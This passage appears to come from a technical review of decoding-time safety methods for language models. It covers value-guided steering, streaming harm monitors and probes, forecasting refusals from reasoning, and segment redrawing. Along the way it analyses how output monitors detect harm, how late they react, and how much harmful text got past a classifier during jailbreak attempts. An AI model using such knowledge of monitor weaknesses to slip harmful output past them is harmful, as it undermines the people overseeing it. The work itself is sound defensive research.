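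Controlled Decoding also has a block-wise form. The base model writes K candidate blocks of M tokens each, the program keeps the one with the highest predicted value at its end, and the process repeats. This generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but the user waits for only one block at a time. The predictor runs once per block instead of once per candidate token. Wang and colleagues use blocks of 4,096 tokens, and scoring them takes less than 1% of the computation.

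### Training each prefix to agree with its next step

The value of a prefix is also the average value one token later. Mudgal and colleagues use this for a second training method, CD-Q, in which the target for an unfinished prefix is

sum over next tokens of p(token | prefix) × current predicted value of (prefix + token)

Only the finished response gets the judge's label, so the predictor learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference learning, a variant that takes less compute, uses only the next token that actually occurred. Rashid and colleagues note that Value Augmented Sampling, a 2024 method related to Controlled Decoding, uses this variant for training.

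The main benefit is a less noisy training target, so the method may need fewer complete outcomes. At the start of the chemist story, the target's variance is 0.166 when the target is the final label and 0.036 when it is the value after the opening. CD-Q can also learn from responses that other models wrote, because it takes the next-token probabilities directly from the base model.

The drawback of next-step training is that errors spread to earlier prefixes. Suppose the predictor wrongly scores the middle that leads to harm at 0.9 instead of 0. The target for opening A then becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, though its true value is 0.60. Regression on final labels would still pull A towards 0.60, because those labels come directly from the endings. Small errors can also add up. If every step overstates the value by 0.001 relative to the next, the first of 500 prefixes is off by 0.5. This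 matters when harm appears late, because information about the harm has to pass back through every intermediate step. According to Zhu and Lu, final-label regression limits the distance from the true value, while next-step training limits the one-step consistency error.

Intermediate versions use several observed steps and then the predictor's own estimate. *Le Critique* (2026), which trains value functions for language models, places training on the final label at one end of this range because it is unbiased but can have high variance.

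Experiments do not clearly favor either method. When Mudgal and colleagues trained predictors of response length, the final-label version was much noisier than CD-Q and did worse in block-wise steering. On pairs of helpful and harmless responses, however, the two were about equally accurate, at 62.9% and 63.1%. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly reports that temporal-difference training gave scores that were more consistent over time, but distinguished successful from failed robot attempts only about as well as final-label regression. A smoother harm score is not necessarily better, since the true value may jump at a single token.

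Next-step training also does not solve the problem of rare outcomes, because the first signal still has to come from a labelled ending. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, therefore gives partial credit to prefixes close in meaning to the right item. A harm judge could likewise use graded scores to give partial credit to near misses.

### What the experiments measured

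One of FUDGE's tasks, completing a rhyming couplet, resembles predicting harm that appears late in a text, because whether a line rhymes depends on its last word. Given the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. The unsteered model never succeeded, a version fine-tuned on the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. In one case, FUDGE needed a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. It could have written "clear" after the seventh syllable, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth.

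The rhyme predictor's input included the required sound and the number of syllables left. A harm predictor couldn't be given a similar countdown, because nobody knows in advance how far away a harmful passage is. Yang and Klein also trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and combined them as if the three were independent. Their 10 million training samples contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single predictor trained to recognize correct couplets would have had almost no positive examples to learn from.

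The FUDGE topic experiment compares forecasting with scoring the next word alone. The measure of success was the average number of distinct related words, from a held-out list, in each 80-token text. FUDGE scored 0.59 and the unsteered model 0.22. A baseline that made a given list of topic words more likely at every step scored 0.14, because it often repeated those words.

Mudgal and colleagues found that token-wise steering improved dialogue little. Block-wise steering helped substantially but did not match best-of-K. Smaller blocks generally did worse, and the researchers tested none longer than 32 tokens. The evaluation is weak evidence about harm because the judging model was asked to pick the more helpful, polite and honest response, with no mention of safety. Block-wise CD-Q was more efficient than best-of-K at producing long responses, since choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about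 as well as choosing among 50 complete responses.

Wang and colleagues tested their predictor on problems from four high-school mathematics competitions. Using it to steer a model with 1.5 billion parameters raised average accuracy to 45.7%, compared with 39.7% for a majority vote, with 256 responses in each case. Steering with a reward model trained on pairs from the same dataset reached 42.3%. Correctness is a property of the final answer, so this is evidence that training on final labels can give useful forecasts over thousands of tokens. The result may not carry over to harm that appears late in a text, because a mistake in a proof may be visible long before the answer, while late harm by definition is not visible early.

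The most direct safety results come from Einbinder and colleagues, who ran Controlled Decoding with their own predictor as a baseline. With λ = 0.2, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 90.5% on HH-RLHF, from 76% to 79.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 88.5% on BeaverTails (the last two are datasets of potentially harmful questions). Standard errors were between two and three points. Adding random noise with twice the usual spread of the scores changed these rates by at most 1.5 points. This is only weak evidence that steering tolerates prediction errors. At λ = 0.2, a token with value 1 gains only 22% in probability relative to a token with value 0, so the steering depends only weakly on the score. The noise was also drawn afresh at each step and could average out over a response, while a trained predictor repeats its errors.

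None of these results separates harm that shows early from harm that shows late. *SingProbe Technical Report* comes closer by comparing the scores of prefixes that were still safe with how their continuations ended, but those scores came from a monitor for unsafe text, not a value predictor.

### How many continuations it takes to see a rare harm

If n independent continuations of a prefix estimate its value, the standard error is √(V(1 − V)/n). Take a prefix with 2% future harm, so V = 0.98. With eight continuations, the standard error is 0.05, more than twice the risk itself. All eight are safe with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%, and the estimate is then that there is no risk at all. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful ending, the number of continuations must satisfy

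1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which takes 149. Estimating the risk to within half a percentage point (one standard error) takes 784.

A learned predictor doesn't need many continuations from each prefix, because it pools results from similar prefixes. Ten thousand prefixes with 2% risk, each continued once, would yield about 200 harmful endings. This is why Wang and colleagues could sample only one continuation at each cut. They took 14 partial solutions per problem and cut each at four random places, which gave 56 continuations per problem.

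Pooling works only if the predictor can identify which prefixes are alike. Suppose one prefix in ten carries a 20% risk, the others carry none, and the predictor cannot distinguish them. It will assign all of them a 2% risk, which is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between them.

Filtering the data can also hide rare endings. Wang and colleagues dropped the roughly one-tenth of problems for which none of the 56 continuations was correct. This is reasonable for mathematics, where such problems may be faulty or too hard. If a safety team dropped every prompt with no harmful continuation among 56, it would lose 32% of the prompts with a 2% risk of harm per continuation and 76% of those with a 0.5% risk.

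### Biases that more samples do not remove

With unlimited data, the predictor learns the probability that the judge will call the response safe, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. For a prefix with a 2% true chance of harm, the predicted chance would converge to 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%, and more than a third of that would come from false alarms. Testing may not reveal these errors. Einbinder and colleagues used the same Llama model to label the training data and evaluate the steered responses, so their results would not show any type of harm that this judge overlooks.

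Another bias comes from the prefixes in the training data. The predictor learns from text that the unsteered model wrote, but steering leads to prefixes that were rare in that text. For example, a steered model might start a recipe, break off, and then return to it in different words. Steering also tends to select prefixes that the predictor overrates. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by taking prefixes from models of four sizes and continuing them all with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training prefixes are then more varied, but the predictor's target is still the value under a single model.

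A value learned from one model's continuations may not suit another model. Compared with majority voting, steering with the same predictor raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 50.5% to 56.4%, but raised a 14-billion-parameter model's only from 59.6% to 61.0%. On one of the four competitions, the larger model scored 59.6% with steering and 67.0% with majority voting. The larger models also had smaller sampling budgets and less room to improve, so the mismatch between predictor and model may not explain the weaker results. Mudgal and colleagues found that a CD-Q predictor still worked well on two larger models in the same family. It seems plausible that predictions of general quality transfer better than predictions of a rare harmful ending, but neither paper tested this.

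Even for the right base model, the value is the chance of a safe ending if steering stops now. In the chemist story, a program with exact values removes every dangerous middle, so the actual chance of a safe ending after opening A is 1, while the value is 0.60. Einbinder and colleagues prove that when steering forbids every token whose true value is below a threshold, the chance of a safe ending from any prefix it reaches is at least the base model's value. For such a method, the value may underestimate the chance of a safe ending but never overestimates it. This guarantee requires true values, however. If the predictor cannot detect dangerous middles, later steering won't remove them, and the chance of a safe ending after A is again 0.60.

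Rashid and colleagues object to any value that depends on the base model, since steering is meant to improve that model. In their example, one token leads equally often to responses with rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to a reward of 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favours the second token, although the best response follows the first. As with PARGS, favouring the second token is a mistake only if later steering can reliably avoid the −6.

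Part of the problem is the order of the calculation. If the target distribution weights each response by the exponential of its reward, the program should average the exponentials rather than exponentiate the average reward. This gives the first token a weight of (e⁶ + e⁻⁶)/2, or about 202, and the second e⁴, or about 55. If the base model finds both tokens equally likely, the first should get 79% of the probability. With λ = 1, the rule of Mudgal and colleagues would give it 2%. A rule can therefore depend on the base model and still leave a real chance of reaching the best response. For safe-or-harmful labels, FUDGE's rule already does the calculation in the right order.

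### Small errors where one ending is rare

Token reweighting depends on ratios between values, while training usually penalises absolute differences. This mismatch has little effect on the choice of token when safe endings are common. For example, an error of 0.01 in a value of 0.90 changes that token's weight by about 1%.

When safe endings are rare, the same mistake can make steering favor the wrong token. Suppose two tokens have true values of 0.001 and 0.002, so the second should get twice the weight of the first. If the predictor scores the first at 0.011 and the second correctly, the first gets more than five times the weight of the second. The squared error on the first token is only 0.0001, so training does little to correct it. In the toy case from Rohatgi and colleagues, where a 20-token response must avoid the letter c, the value at the start is only 0.0003, so an average error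 of 0.01 would be far too large.

When harm is rare, the accuracy a score needs depends on how a method uses it. Scores of 0.999 and 0.989 represent harm risks of 0.1% and 1.1%, but they are almost the same as multipliers. Reweighting would therefore barely separate the two prefixes, even with exact scores, and would leave later steps to remove the remaining risk. A method that limits risk or decides when to alert someone would need to tell the two prefixes apart.

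### Sampling continuations while the model writes

A program could also skip the predictor and sample continuations while generating the response. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* does this for reasoning problems to estimate how much each candidate step raises the expected quality. For harm, the base model would finish each candidate several times and the judge would label the results. These estimates have no training error, and they apply to the exact prefix that steering has reached, however unusual it is. But the judge can still make errors, and the estimates still rely on the assumption that the unsteered model writes the rest.

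Sampling continuations during generation takes a lot of compute. For a 500-token response, sampling eight continuations for each of four candidates every 32 tokens generates about 16 × 4 × 8 × 250 = 128,000 extra tokens if the continuations average 250 tokens. That is enough for 256 complete responses, so best-of-256 would be a natural alternative. Sampling eight continuations for each of ten candidates at every token would take 10 million tokens. A learned predictor needs much less compute, even if it has to score each candidate token separately, as ARGS does.

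Eight continuations per candidate are also too few to detect small risks reliably. If four candidates each carry a 2% risk, all 32 continuations are safe 52% of the time, and any difference between candidates is due to chance. Larger risks are easier to detect. After opening A, where 40% of endings are harmful, eight continuations include at least one harmful ending 98% of the time.

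## Monitors that read a response as it is written, and whether they warn before harm appears

A stream monitor scores a response after every token, and the service stops the output if the score passes a threshold. If these scores also forecast harm, a steering method could use them instead of sampled continuations or a trained value predictor, with almost no extra computation.

A monitor can, however, either detect the onset of harm, raising its score as soon as harmful content appears, or anticipate harm, raising its score while the text so far is still safe because the likely continuations are not. A monitor that only detects onset gives a visible-harm score, which made no difference to the chemist story. A monitor anticipates harm if, among prefixes that are still safe, those it scores higher have more harmful continuations.

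Most monitors can also use the prompt, which complicates the test. A harmful request makes a harmful answer more likely, whatever the response contains so far. If the test mixed many different prompts, a score that only detected harmful requests would therefore seem to predict harm before it appeared.

### Separate monitors and probes

Some monitors are separate language models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced one called Qwen3Guard-Stream, which receives each token as the base model writes it and classifies it as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Another part of the monitor classifies the user's prompt.

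Other monitors are probes, small classifiers that take the base model's internal activations as input. The base model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the model itself takes roughly 54 billion, about 140,000 times as many.

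SingProbe, from Ant Group, passes activations from three layers through a small attention block. The version for Ling-3.0-flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, has about 5 million parameters and slows the generation of each token by less than 0.5%. At every token it gives one score for how unsafe the response is, one for the risk of made-up facts, and eight for the intent of the prompt. Activations could help predict harm before it appears, since they may contain information about the rest of the response that the text does not yet show.

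### How the continuations of safe prefixes end

*SingProbe Technical Report* contains the most direct test of whether a monitor warns before harm appears. The Ant Group team collected 500 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a safe prefix, with 350 drawn from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. They recorded the unsafety score at the last token of each prefix, then used Ling-3.0-flash to generate eight continuations for each pair. They used a separate guard model to judge the 4,000 continuations.

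About 12% of the continuations were unsafe. The rate was about 2% for the prefixes with the lowest scores, and 8%, 14%, 16%, 20% and 43% for the five highest-scoring groups. Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of one prefix's risk, but averaging over a group reduces the noise. Without a published correlation coefficient or group sizes, it is hard to tell how much of the variation in risk the score captures.

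A difference between 2% and 43% would be very useful for steering, which only has to favour one prefix over another, but less useful for deciding when to stop a response. Even in the highest group, 57% of continuations were safe, so a service that stopped every response in that group would stop more safe responses than unsafe ones.

The team argues that the monitor cannot merely be reacting to harmful content, because every prefix was safe when it was scored. If the annotations are right, this rules out a reaction to harmful words in the response, but the monitor could still be reacting to the prompt. The 500 pairs mix many prompts, and the activations at the end of a prefix depend on the prompt as well as the response. Telling unsafe examples from safe ones would not be enough to explain the result, because even if every unsafe continuation came from the 350 unsafe examples, those examples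 would average only 17%, well below 43%. But Ling-3.0-flash probably complies with some harmful requests much more often than others, and a score that reflected this could produce the whole trend without using anything in the response. Comparing the monitor's score with one taken before the response began would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The test also covers only a short lead time. In SingStreamBench, the team's benchmark, the safe prefix of a harmful response ends just before the first sentence that makes it unsafe. If the team cut these 500 prefixes the same way, the monitor warned one sentence before harm appeared in the original response. That may be early enough to choose a different sentence, but the test gives little evidence about whether the monitor can predict harm from the opening of a long response.

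The results also illustrate how much future harm depends on the model that writes the rest of the response. Seventy per cent of the prefixes came from unsafe examples, but Ling-3.0-flash continued only 12% of the texts unsafely.

### Removing the riskiest branches

The team then tested whether it could use the score to choose between continuations of the same prefix. They started from the 16 safe prefixes mentioned earlier, for which three to five of eight continuations had been unsafe. From each prefix, they sampled 24 different chunks of 64 tokens, recorded the score at the end of each chunk, and continued each chunk eight times. This gave 384 branches and 3,072 judged responses. They simulated removing the branches with the highest scores.

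| Share of branches removed | Unsafe continuations, removing at random | Unsafe continuations, removing by SingProbe score | Unsafe continuations, removing by observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 76% | 53% | 53% |
| 90% | about 76% | about 22% | close to 0% |

The last column is a best case, in which the program ranks branches by how many of their continuations were unsafe. It is somewhat too optimistic, because the same eight continuations are used both to rank a branch and to measure its harm. For example, a branch with a 20% risk has a 17% chance of showing no harm in eight continuations.

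The effect is large, and comparing branches from the same prompts should reduce the prompt's influence but may not remove it. It is unclear whether the team ranked branches separately for each prompt or ranked all 384 together. If they ranked them together, the program could have lowered the average simply by dropping most branches from the riskiest prompts.

A bigger concern is that the chunks may already have been unsafe. The starting prefixes were safe, but a 64-token chunk is about 50 words, which is enough to begin a harmful answer. The averages suggest that many chunks did. If all the branches average 76% and the half that remains averages 53%, the removed half must average 2 × 76 − 53 = 99%. Nearly every continuation of those branches was unsafe, so the outcome was practically settled by the end of the chunk. Some of these chunks may have contained no harmful words yet, like the dangerous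 middles in the chemist story, but it seems more likely that most already contained visible harm, in which case the monitor only had to detect it.

The 76% is odd, because the team chose prefixes with unsafe rates of 38% to 63%. The requirement that the 24 chunks be distinct may explain it. Refusals tend to begin in similar ways, so dropping duplicates could have removed more refusals than harmful answers. If this guess is right, the branches do not represent what the base model would normally write.

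Scoring takes almost no compute here, and most of the added compute goes to generating text that is then discarded. Removing half the branches means generating two chunks for each one kept, and removing 90% means generating ten, or 640 tokens to advance by 64. The team did not steer complete responses chunk by chunk or check whether the surviving answers were useful. The pruning results are therefore good evidence that the score can identify bad branches soon after they begin, but weaker evidence that it can do so beforehand.

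### Training a monitor when only whole responses have labels

Most safety datasets label a finished response as safe or harmful without marking where the harm begins. Whether a monitor learns to anticipate harm depends largely on how developers turn that label into training targets for individual tokens.

The simplest way to train a monitor is final-label regression, which is also used to train value predictors and gives every prefix the label of the whole response. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor this way at Anthropic to block information about weapons. Its training responses were largely synthetic, so its scores need not match the future harm of the model it guards.

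*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that copying a response's label to its earlier parts marks harmless openings as unsafe. As with PARGS, these errors can average out, but not if harmful prompts in the training data nearly always come with harmful answers. The monitor can then learn to give a high score to every answer to such a prompt, starting from the first word. SingProbe's training data therefore pairs unsafe prompts with refusals and safe alternatives as well as harmful answers.

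During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far in the response. This matches how a service uses the monitor, since the service cannot undo a decision to stop a response. It also penalizes early false alarms more heavily, because a high score at the start of a safe response counts as an error at every later token.

According to *SingProbe Technical Report*, the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream generated several continuations from each prefix, calculated the share that were unsafe, and had a language model check the result. Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor to predict this kind of share, which estimates future harm. The Qwen team instead used it to label where a response becomes unsafe. The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Generating eight continuations averaging 150 tokens from each prefix of one 300-token response would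 produce 360,000 tokens.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids sampling by weighting the loss towards tokens that the monitor already scores as harmful. Training on a harmful response then depends mostly on the part that looks harmful and little on the opening. Anthropic found that this weighting worked best when combined with smoothing of the token scores. The tests measured how many harmful exchanges got past the monitor at a fixed rate of false refusals, but not how early the monitor reacted.

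The SingProbe team points out that such weights are unreliable at the start of training, when a high score may be random. Their own weights therefore depend on how much the scores vary:

weight of a token = exp(b × score / T) / sum over the response's tokens of exp(b × score / T)

Here T is a fixed temperature, and b rises from 0 to 1 as the scores in a training batch become more spread out. Early in training, b is close to 0 and all tokens count about equally. Later, the highest-scoring tokens dominate. These should be the harmful tokens when the response is harmful. In a safe response they are false alarms, and training lowers their scores.

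The chemist story shows what these choices do to an early warning. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that the opening is half of each response and that the tokens after it make the outcome obvious. With equal weights, the best scores for openings A and B are 40% and 2%, their exact future harm. With the highest score so far, a high opening score counts against safe responses for twice as many tokens, so the best score for A is

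0.4 / (0.4 + 2 × 0.6) = 25%

For SingProbe's rule, suppose that harmful text currently scores 0.9, everything else scores 0.1, b is 1 and T is 0.2 (a value chosen for this illustration). The opening then gets 1.8% of the weight in a harmful response, but 50% in a safe one. If the weights stay at those levels, the best score for A is

0.4 × 0.018 / (0.4 × 0.018 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 2.3%

| Training rule | Best score for opening A | Best score for opening B |
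|---|---|---|
| Final label on every prefix, equal weights | 40% | 2% |
| Highest score so far | 25% | 1% |
| Confidence weighting | 2.3% | 0.07% |

Confidence weighting brings both scores close to zero, but A still scores higher than B. This may be why SingProbe's scores could predict the risk of safe prefixes even though its training gives less weight to the openings of harmful responses. The order is enough for pruning, which only removes the branches with the highest scores, but not for token reweighting. If a program treated one minus these scores as values, it would multiply the probabilities of A and B by 0.977 and 0.999 and choose A 49% of the time, instead of the 38% in the target distribution. Rescaling could correct this if the distortion were constant, but it varies with the length of the opening and the scores of the text after it.

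Wei and colleagues instead learn where harm begins from the monitor's own earlier scores. In the first training pass, every token of a harmful response has the harmful label. Later passes lower the targets for early tokens, and the targets rise towards the end of the response where the monitor's score rose in the previous pass. A penalty also discourages the score from falling from one token to the next. This suits a monitor that looks for a single point of no return, but exact future harm can rise only if it can also fall, because its changes average zero while the base model writes.

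### A benchmark that rewards silence before harm appears

SingStreamBench measures whether monitors react at the right time. The Ant Group team built it because most unsafe responses in existing datasets are harmful almost from the start, so a monitor could do well by reacting to the request alone. The main version has 210 manually checked examples, and a larger one has 2,428. To find where harm begins, the team split each response into sentences and had a language model judge the text up to the end of each sentence, stopping when it first judged the text unsafe.

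Some examples put background information, a disclaimer or answers to harmless questions before the harmful part. Others contain a safe refusal of a harmful request, or a safe ending for a prefix that also occurs before unsafe text. These are sensible ways to catch monitors that overreact. But a harmful answer with a disclaimer added afterwards is not much like a response in which harm naturally appears late. The disclaimer played no part in producing the harm, so a monitor that has read only the prompt and the disclaimer may have nothing but the prompt to help it predict the harm.

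The benchmark's main measure is the token-level AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. All tokens before the onset of harm count as safe, so a correct early warning lowers the AUC just as a false alarm does in a response that stays safe to the end.

A score that gave exact future harm would therefore get an AUC below 1. In the chemist story, suppose that the opening, middle and ending are equally long and that only tokens in harmful endings are labelled harmful. Exact future harm is already 1 throughout the dangerous middles, which contain 7.5% of the tokens labelled safe. These tokens tie with the harmful ones, and a tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.96. A score for visible harm would get an AUC of 1, although it would give no warning before the harm appears.

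The team's comparison shows the same pattern. They trained four probes on the same data and base model, changing only the training method. On the 210 examples, token-level AUC was 0.918 for the probe with equal weights, 0.953 for the version with Anthropic's weighting, and 0.960 for SingProbe. In principle, equal weights give the best estimate of future harm, so early warnings could explain part of that probe's lower score. It was also somewhat worse at classifying whole responses (0.968 against 0.992), which suggests that it made ordinary mistakes too. Running the test on 500 safe prefixes with all four probes would help settle this, but the team ran it only with SingProbe.

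A stream monitor can reasonably give no warning before harm appears. A service that ended every story beginning with opening A would cut off three safe stories for every two harmful ones. A steering method can act on the same 40% risk by choosing a different next sentence, without ending the response. A good result on SingStreamBench therefore helps in choosing a monitor to stop responses, but it doesn't show whether the monitor's score would work well as a value for steering.

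### Separate scores for onset and future risk

One way round the conflict is to train separate scores, as the Ant Group team did in SingProbe-Med, a version for a medical language model with 100 billion parameters. Its error-boundary score marks the first point at which a medical error can be confirmed. Its future-risk score indicates whether such an error is likely within the next 1 to 32 tokens. Two further scores assess whether the answer as a whole is moving towards a harmful conclusion and whether the current passage makes an important medical claim.

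When a combination of these scores passes set thresholds, the program changes how the model chooses its next tokens. It favours tokens that are less likely under a copy trained to make typical medical errors than under the model itself. The full method changed 25.0% of erroneous answers into safe or uncertain ones, half of them clearly safe, but made 1.8% of safe answers worse. Limiting each intervention to 64 tokens kept nearly all of the benefit (24.3%) and added an estimated two seconds to a 37-second response. Running both models throughout would have added almost 24 seconds.

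The timing results are less clear. Among harmful answers with a confirmable error, 55% of the first interventions came at or before the point where the error became confirmable. This figure combines early warnings with detections exactly at that point. It also depends on how readily the program intervened, which can be calculated from the other results. The full version corrected 25.0% of all erroneous answers and 30.3% of the erroneous answers in which it intervened. If answers without an intervention stayed the same, it intervened in 25.0 / 30.3 = 83% of erroneous answers. By the same calculation, it intervened in 27% of safe answers, since 1.84% of all safe answers and 6.78% of those with an intervention got worse.

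A monitor that intervenes in more than a quarter of harmless answers will sometimes act before an error by chance. When the team set stricter limits on false alarms, the monitor missed many more harmful answers. It identified 52% of them when false alarms were limited to 10% of harmless answers, and 12% when the limit was 1%. Results for the future-risk score alone would be better evidence of anticipation, but the team reports results only for the combined system.

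### Predicting the answer from the model's early reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more time to predict the answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether the chain of thought can be used to predict if the model will refuse a harmful request or comply with it. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used an automatic judge to label the answer.

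Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the last sentence. They compared it with methods that read the reasoning as text, including GPT-4.1, trained classifiers and human annotators. They scored each method out of 100 using the F1 score for safe answers, which combines the share of safe answers a method finds with how often its "safe" predictions are right. On one set of 313 harmful prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69, while GPT-4.1-nano and a classifier that looked for harmful content in the reasoning each scored 52. Guessing at random in the right proportions scored 27.

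In a smaller comparison on 60 examples, the probe also beat the human annotators. Annotators who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length. For two other reasoning models, the probe had the highest F1 score, but a text classifier did better on a measure that covers all thresholds, slightly for one model and clearly for the other.

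These results are evidence that activations can contain information about the coming answer that the text does not make obvious. The reasoning sometimes looked safe before a harmful answer, and sometimes discussed harmful details before a refusal. A probe that only detected harmful content in the reasoning should not have beaten a classifier built for that purpose by 17 points.

The prompt still explains a good part of the early predictions. Before the probe received any of the reasoning, its F1 score was about 50, and it rose roughly linearly to between 75 and 80 by the end. The probe could have reached 50 by learning which harmful requests the model tends to refuse, but not by separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because all the prompts were harmful. The later rise is better evidence of anticipation, because it came from the reasoning.

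Chan and colleagues also trained probes to predict the outcome many sentences ahead. After 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, these scored 50 to 60 for answers that came 50 sentences later. After five sentences or fewer, they scored only 35 to 40. Probes trained on complete reasoning did even better when applied early, which suggests that whether the model refuses or complies is often determined well before it finishes.

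These probes predict whether the model will refuse or comply, which is usually visible in the first sentence of the answer. A response that begins as a harmless story and turns harmful on its third page involves a different kind of uncertainty, because early in the story the later harm may not yet be determined, leaving nothing for a probe to detect.

### How much harmful text appears before the monitor stops it

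Another test examined what users would have seen before a monitor stopped the response. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 attempts to get chemical-weapons information from a Claude model protected by two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the output. Together the classifiers blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the output classifier blocked a response, the researchers cut the text at the token where the score first passed the threshold. A language model judged that the text before that point was already harmful in 117 cases.

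Sharma and colleagues describe this as a failure to stop the output early enough in 1.17% of attempts. That figure correctly measures the protection the whole system offers. The output classifier's own failure rate depends on how many responses it cut off, which they do not report. That number can't be more than the 9,670 blocked attempts, so at least 1.2% of the cut-offs came too late. If the prompt classifier had blocked 9,000 attempts and left 670 for the output classifier, 17% of the cut-offs would have come too late.

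The output classifier reads only the response, so it could not have stopped these responses early just by recognising a harmful prompt. But it could do well on this test without anticipating harm. The judge compared each fragment with a full answer from a model without safeguards, and the first sentences of a harmful answer may reveal its purpose without giving much useful detail. A monitor that detected that purpose quickly would do well. The attempts were also aimed at getting harmful answers from the start, so they probably include few responses that turned harmful late.

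Even a short delay can matter. In an earlier test with human participants, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response. One participant initially appeared to have defeated the system completely, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to this error.

### Predicting the coming text before judging it

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit forecast to a stream monitor, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, with 0.6 billion parameters. When this monitor flags a token as unsafe, a second copy with extra trained weights writes a short summary of what is likely to come next, reasons about the whole text, and gives its own judgement. The program stops the response only if both judgements are "unsafe". This is meant to avoid stopping sensitive but harmless text, such as a passage that mentions an overdose in order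 to explain how to prevent one.

To train the second copy, the researchers cut responses at random points and had GPT-4o write the summaries and the reasoning. They used another model to discard summaries that did not match the real continuation. They also changed how they trained the original monitor, using those parts of the training signal from the reasoning data that agreed with its safety training. Removing each change in turn shows what it contributed:

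| Version | Harmless responses blocked, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Harmless responses blocked, DeepSeek-R1 | Attacks that succeeded, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 7.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.4% |
| Without the forecasting step | 28.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% | 6.5% |
| Without the changed training | 7.1% | 17.1% | 9.3% | 8.7% |

The forecasting step greatly reduced false alarms but made almost no difference to detection, because it can only cancel alarms that the first monitor has raised. If that monitor does not flag the chemist's promise to dictate a recipe, the program never makes a forecast. The improvement in detection came from the changed training.

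It is also uncertain how much of the reduction in false alarms came from predicting the future. Removing the forecasting step removed the summary, the reasoning and the second judgement together. Any reasonably good second opinion would reduce false alarms if both judgements had to agree. A version that kept the reasoning but left out the summary would show what the prediction added.

The step also delays action on genuine alarms, and the base model keeps writing while it runs. Wang and colleagues found that total running time stayed close to that of the original monitor, but they did not measure how much harmful text appeared while the program waited for the second judgement. To catch late harm with the forecast, a program would have to run it on text that still looks safe, perhaps at the end of each sentence, and let it trigger alarms on its own.

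## Redrawing text that scores badly: segment rejection and value-filtered decoding

A stream monitor that stops a harmful response leaves the user with a fragment. In redrawing, a program instead discards only the latest piece of text and has the base model write another.

The redrawn piece can be any length, and Rohatgi and colleagues describe the two extremes. A program can draw complete responses until the judge accepts one, which samples exactly from the target distribution and needs no estimate of how unfinished text will turn out. Or it can draw single tokens and accept each with a probability proportional to its estimated value, which gives the same output as token reweighting. In a toy example where a 20-token response must avoid the letter c, the first method draws about 3,300 complete responses on average, while the second draws about 30 tokens in all. But the second method depends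 on a good score for unfinished text.

### CARDS: redrawing one segment at a time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed CARDS, a method between these extremes, in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*. CARDS generates a short segment, scores it and redraws it if the score is too low.

The program decides where a segment ends using the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and higher at the start of a new one. The program therefore cuts the text just before any token where the entropy reaches a set threshold, or after a maximum length such as 32 tokens. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold that gives 5 to 10 segments per response.

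A reward model for finished responses then scores the prompt, the accepted text and the new segment together. The program accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((score − required score) / β))

and otherwise draws another from the same point. At the authors' setting of β = 0.7, a segment that misses the required score by one point has a 24% chance of acceptance, and one that misses it by three points has a 1.4% chance. The required score rises as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

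CARDS is much faster than ARGS. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and responses of up to 128 tokens, ARGS called the reward model 5,120 times per response and CARDS called it 39 times. For 100 responses, ARGS took 239 minutes, best-of-20 took 235 and CARDS took 76.

CARDS reduced harmful answers modestly. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer fell from 100% to 93% with LLaMA and from 71% to 63% with a Mistral model. Yet on HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 rated CARDS responses at least as good as unsteered LLaMA's in 99% of cases. The reward model apparently improved general quality far more than harmlessness.

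### Why a complete segment is easier to score

A prefix that stops at the end of a sentence looks more like a finished response than one that stops mid-phrase. CARDS therefore needs sensible scores only at a few natural stopping points, while ARGS needs them after every token. Li and colleagues found that entropy-based cuts brought the reward model's accuracy on partial text closest to its accuracy on finished text, and that partial scores correlated more strongly with final scores under these cuts than under fixed-length ones.

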